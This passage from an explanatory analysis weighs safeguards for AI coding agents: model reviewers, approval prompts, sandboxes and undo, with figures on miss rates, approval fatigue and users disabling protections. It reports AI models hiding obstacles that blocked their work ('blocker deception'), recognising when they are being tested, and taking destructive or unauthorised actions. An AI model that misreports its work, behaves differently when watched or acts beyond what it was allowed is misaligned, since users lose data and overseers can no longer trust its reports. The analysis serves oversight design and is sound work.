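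Multiplying by the recovery share also assumes that the harmful actions a reviewer misses are as easy to reverse as those it catches. If eight of the 20 harmful actions are permanent, a person who stops about three could leave five to eight permanent losses, depending on which three. The model could leave at most three or four, and possibly none. These ranges don't overlap, so the model would still do better at the miss rates in the table, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate as precise as "1 or 2".

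The same problem arises when an organisation adds a second reviewer. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their decisions had been independent of the model's. Commands that looked harmless to the model apparently tended to look harmless to people too, so two reviewers provide less protection than multiplying their miss rates suggests.

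Accident counts also vary by chance. If 20 harmful actions were attempted each month and the model's true miss rate were exactly 17%, between one and seven would get through in about 96% of months. A company that compares accident counts from the month before and the month after adding a safeguard will therefore usually learn very little about its effect.

### What safeguards do to output and working time

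Anthropic reports that, at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say how it got this figure or mention adjusting for differences between the groups. Auto mode was optional on these plans when Anthropic published the figure, so developers who already produced many changes may have been the most eager to turn it on. Pull requests also vary in size and value, and a developer can split one piece of work into several.

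If auto mode caused the whole difference, it would have cut the time per pull request by 20%. Self-selection probably inflates this estimate, so the true reduction may well be smaller. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That is expected after removing most of the prompts, and it doesn't show that people finish their work sooner.

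Yan ran a controlled comparison, though with a simulated agent. People who approved all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds deciding, and 94.1% of the necessary actions went ahead. When a model cleared eight of the actions first, those figures were 120 seconds and 96.9%. The model had removed mostly easy decisions, so the average time per prompt rose from about eight seconds to 12, and total time fell by only 16% although there were 44% fewer prompts. These are raw averages, and Yan did not test whether the differences between these two groups could be due to chance.

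Setting rules in advance did not clearly save time either. Participants who did so saw about 11 prompts and spent 129 seconds, including the time to write the rules. The estimated saving compared with approving everything was 13 seconds, with a 95% interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects a larger saving over longer use because people write the rules only once. Rules set to "never" blocked 31 actions that went too far, but also 11 that the task required.

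An average can also obscure how many requests users face early on. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that asks users before disclosing their private data. It made 3.8 requests per task on average, or 1.5 when it remembered earlier answers, but one early task required 57. A user who meets such a task on the first day may turn the system off before its memory becomes useful. A competing system, Conseca, averaged 0.2 requests per task because its agent often decided on its own that a disclosure was safe. GAAP also took longer than an unprotected agent and used more tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use.

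Model review also uses extra tokens. Anthropic says the number per tool call is small, and in August 2026 it stopped charging Claude Code users on its individual and Team plans for these tokens.

### How one safeguard can weaken another

A strict sandbox blocks more mistakes, but it also blocks more legitimate work, and the resulting prompts can lead users to switch it off. Zhong and colleagues found reports of users doing this. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks. These cases show that users do turn off protections, but not how often a stricter sandbox is the reason. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, but that figure doesn't show how many of those were because of a sandbox.

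A stricter safeguard can prevent less harm overall if users turn it off more often. Suppose a strict sandbox would prevent 80% of harm if it were always on, but users turn it off in 40% of sessions. If harm is equally common in all sessions, the sandbox prevents 48% of it. A looser sandbox would prevent only 60% if always on, but if users turn it off in 10% of sessions, it prevents 54%. The real result for the strict sandbox could be worse, because users are most likely to turn it off when the agent is doing something unusual. The log should therefore record how often each safeguard was on.

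Permission rules can also leave decisions to approval prompts. Before setting their rules, Yan's participants said what they would want the agent to do in some example cases. Where they had said "never" but later set the rule to "ask", they approved 24 of 56 actions that went beyond the task. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the prompt appears, which is when people are most inclined to agree.

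Undo might make people check less, since mistakes seem to matter less when they can be reversed, but there is little direct evidence of this. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues in interviews that they pay less attention to requests inside a sandbox, and easy undo could have a similar effect. Yan suggests letting reversible actions proceed after a short countdown, with a chance to cancel or undo them, but did not test how this would affect people's attention.

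If undo works, reviewers can reasonably check less, because mistakes do less damage. But they may also check less carefully when an action cannot be undone. In the example with 20 harmful actions, suppose that reviewers catch half and nothing can be restored, so ten losses are permanent. The company then adds undo that can reverse 12 of the 20 actions, and the catch rate drops to 20%. Permanent losses fall to 6.4, but losses from the eight actions that cannot be undone rise from four to 6.4. If those eight include the most serious actions, such as leaking a customer list, total harm could increase. Stating in the approval prompt that an action is irreversible might limit this effect.

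### Whether better models will make safeguards needless

Some recent results support the idea that better models will solve the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. OpenAI says the model asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and keeps working on whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody answers, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits before consequential decisions. This is close to the behaviour that follows from calculating a question's value.

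The next models improved less evenly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

An unreported obstacle can cause harm even if the agent does nothing improper. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a folder to an archive, and the agent cannot open one of the files. If it reports that the job is done, the user may delete the originals. A reviewer would have seen no dangerous action, and the user would have no reason to look for the missing file until they needed it. The harness can reduce this risk by listing failed tool calls next to the agent's summary.

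OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Because the instructions improve the harness rather than the model, a company that uses the same model in another harness might not benefit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. He argues that this means OpenAI is losing ground, because alignment gets harder as models become more capable. The system card's summary also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, the improvement in the simulated workplace may overstate how well it behaves in a real one.

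Companies may also give better models more work. If a new model halves the share of harmful actions but a company delegates four times as many actions to it, the number of harmful actions doubles. And a model with better judgment will still lack any fact that the user left out and that it can't find, such as which colleague still needs a branch.

The argument is stronger against some safeguards than others. If only two of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 20, prompts for every action would take about 50 hours for each harmful action stopped, even if the catch rate stayed the same. At that point the company should drop most of its routine prompts. But a credential limited to one project takes no more of anyone's time when the agent makes fewer mistakes, and it still limits the damage from those that remain. OpenAI's approach to its most capable models is consistent with this. *Managing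 frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after the GPT-6.2 announcement, lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside OpenAI's work on the models' behaviour.
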